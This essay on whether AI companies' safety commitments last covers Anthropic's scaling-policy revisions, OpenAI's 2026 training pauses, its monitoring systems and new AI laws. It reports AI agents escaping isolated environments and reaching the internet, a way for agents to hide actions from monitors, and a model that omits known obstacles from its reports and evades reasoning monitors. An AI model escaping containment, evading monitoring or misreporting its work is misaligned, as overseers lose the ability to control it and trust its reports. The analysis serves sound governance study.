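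Enforcing a fixed limit on risk requires more precision than this. Suppose assessors put the existential risk from a company at 0.3 percent a month but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The true figure could be from 0.03 to 3 percent, so they can't tell whether the company meets a 1 percent limit. A regulator could allow for the error by requiring a best estimate below 0.1 percent. If better evidence reduced the possible error to a factor of two, the regulator could allow a best estimate of up to 0.5 percent, which would give the company a strong reason to let outsiders measure its risk.

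## Whether safety commitments last

Even a limit that assessors can measure accurately controls risk only while somebody enforces it. People lose protection if a company stops running a monitor or breaks a promise to pause.

If a set of safeguards has a 5 percent chance of lapsing each year, the chance that it lasts 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent with the safeguards and 2 percent without them. Over 20 years, the chance of catastrophe would be 2 percent if the safeguards were certain to last, but about 15 percent if they had a 5 percent chance each year of lapsing permanently.

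Making the safeguards ten times more effective while they last would lower the chance of catastrophe only to about 14 percent. Halving the chance of a lapse would lower it to about 9 percent. Limiting each lapse to a year would help even more, lowering it to about 4 percent.

To keep total risk acceptable by reducing the risk of each use, companies would need to maintain their safeguards for decades. Their written commitments are only about three years old.

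### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, relied on if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards ready or pause training more powerful models until it did. The policy described the safeguards for the next level of capability in detail but left those for later levels largely undefined.

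In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed staff to develop filters against chemical and biological weapons. The company switched these filters on in May 2025, along with other protections.

Anthropic also made some of its rules easier to meet around the time it had to meet them. In 2024, after finding that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its three-month schedule allowed, it extended the schedule to six months to avoid rushed testing. The delay was probably harmless, as Anthropic says. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger protections, it narrowed their security standard so that they no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Other revisions were stricter, such as a new threshold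 for models that could help state weapons programmes.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further. Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt regardless of what others did from a more ambitious set it recommended for the whole industry. It also dropped the general promise to pause, so it no longer had to stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company can do that, so the clarification doesn't replace the promise.

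The new policy requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. It also requires a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic first explains that the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but it couldn't use such ambiguous evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

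Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in by the time models became this capable, but the policy climate moved towards competitiveness and growth. One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it couldn't provide the required security. Under version 3.0, it can continue and describe the gap in a risk report. Anthropic could have avoided the conflict by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, and it was right not to. GovAI also preferred this openness to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But critics can reply that a promise to pause matters only once it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise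 before then. If one company can't provide the required security alone, that is a good reason to want government help, but it doesn't make going ahead without the security safe.

The July 2026 version still lets Anthropic go ahead in such a case, but Anthropic needs extra approval if its justification relies heavily on the danger from other developers.

### OpenAI's framework after the Hugging Face attack

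OpenAI adopted a similar policy within a few months of Anthropic's. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

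The rule for Critical models took effect in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that the company paused internal work that fell short of its stricter requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had therefore paused work to follow a rule before it was sure the rule applied, which is good evidence that written commitments can affect what a company does.

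By then, OpenAI had also started rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and left out some training and use of models with tools. It had since begun requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it monitored every use with tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning of a serious security violation is false.

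OpenAI later built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), output from the most capable research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. A company is much less likely to lose such a safeguard by accident. When Anthropic's biological filters stopped covering its contractors, by contrast, the models kept answering and nobody noticed for eleven months.

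OpenAI could still decide to remove its safeguards, and it has a financial reason to. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A competitor that skipped the monitoring would save about $200 million for every $1 billion it spent on running such models.

The thresholds themselves have survived so far. In November, OpenAI still rated its new GPT-6.2 models on the same scale of High and Critical.

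### How long the 2026 pauses lasted

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI paused again in September. The table shows what it held back, for how long, and what it did before proceeding.

| What OpenAI held back | How long | What it did before moving ahead |
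|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Was doing smaller training runs and checking its safeguards first |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Fixed flaws that its own agents found, and cut off internet access |
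| GPT-6.1 Astra | Scrapped | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing the delay |

According to the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today, OpenAI made its September pause broader than the August one, although it considered the incident behind it less serious than earlier ones. In that incident, an agent got around the limits on its internet access, and a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI said it would abandon the affected training run and might pause again. The company would probably have reacted less strongly if it had been growing used to such incidents.

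OpenAI had promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's Vietnamese report *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*. It tested its defences by having teams of agents try to break out. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and reported that it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

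This was a serious test, but OpenAI decided to resume training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither group had verified the fixes.

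The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and customers could use ChatGPT throughout. The pauses interrupted what Gan calls the step hazard, the risk of advancing to stronger models, but not the state hazard, the risk from models already in use. They reduced later risk mainly through the safeguards OpenAI added, and 25 days may be too short to find the less obvious problems.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case to judge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held the model back because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. According to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often omits known obstacles when it reports on its work. In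 some tests, it is also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on the version the company rejected. But the delay didn't produce a model safer than GPT-6 in every important respect. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting the problems plainly but doubts that the company's safeguards would be enough when they mattered most.

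Anthropic slowed down too. Beijing Business Today reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

### What laws add

Anthropic's log lists seven versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and April 2026, or about one revision every five months, though most of the changes were small. A company can't change a law by itself, and legislators usually need longer than five months to change one.

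President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. A company that withdrew would face criticism and perhaps government pressure, as it would if it broke its own safety policy.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a developer for ignoring its framework, but a developer that openly weakens the framework may still comply with the law.

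OpenAI addresses its legal duties in California and Europe in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those duties and uses its own definitions of catastrophic risk. OpenAI is freest to drop the practices that the law doesn't require, and these may matter most for the most capable models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had made the repairs it described, which METR and Redwood Research couldn't confirm at OpenAI. But an audit against a company's own framework can't establish that the framework is strict enough.

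The European Union can do more. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can use these powers even if a company stops cooperating, but their effect will depend on how willing it is to use them against the largest American developers.

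Courts may also impose duties. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. If the state wins, OpenAI would have to maintain those safeguards even if it rewrote its own framework, but the order wouldn't bind other developers.

These measures set duties for individual developers or their models, but none limits total risk. Some apply only to models trained with more than a specified amount of computing power. As with the proposed monthly cap on each company, total risk rises as the number of developers grows, even if they all follow every rule. A regulator could respond by tightening everyone's duties, but these laws don't require it to.

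### Erosion or tightening

Anthropic's policy history supports the view that competition weakens safety commitments. The company gave up its promise to pause partly because it couldn't count on others to pause too. Competitive pressure has continued, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to list on the stock market.

Company policies also make safety commitments easy to weaken over time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies commonly include both conditions for halting development and procedures for changing the policy. A company can therefore follow its policy at every step and never halt, if it changes the conditions before a model meets them.

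OpenAI's behaviour since July is better evidence that incidents make companies stricter. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack started a wider change in how AI companies think about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). OpenAI accepted delays and higher costs, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for ways to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries.

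Anthropic weakened a promise about models it hadn't yet built, while OpenAI mostly strengthened its defences against failures it had just seen. Companies may well do both, becoming more careful about familiar failures and less committed to stopping for unfamiliar ones. That would work fairly well for harms that start small, but badly for an irreversible catastrophe, because there would be no later model to make safer.

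Tightening safety rules after incidents also limits risk only if incidents happen often enough. Suppose competition leads companies to accept 20 percent more risk each year, and each serious incident leads them to cut that risk by half. One incident every 3.8 years would keep the accepted risk steady. If better safeguards reduced this to one incident a decade, the accepted risk would roughly triple every ten years. Laws could slow this drift by keeping the stricter rules in force between incidents.

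The next few years should provide better evidence of whether safety commitments last. Erosion would look more likely if companies redefined thresholds shortly before their models reached them, cut monitoring to save computing power, or paused for less time after more serious incidents. OpenAI's new framework will be an early test, because the company could keep, strengthen or drop the requirement for safeguards while developing Critical models.

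If a company paused while a competitor was ahead and resumed only after outsiders had verified its repairs, that would be strong evidence that safety commitments are tightening. It would also be evidence if the monitoring introduced in 2026 were still running after two or three years without a major incident, or if legislators made it compulsory.

Even a short record could help estimate how often safety commitments lapse, if someone tracked enough specific ones. If ten commitments were tracked for three years, one or two would lapse on average at a 5 percent annual chance of lapsing, and about five at a 20 percent chance. The commitments aren't independent, though. When one company backs out of a commitment, others have a reason to follow, so several lapses in the same month might reflect a single change in the industry.
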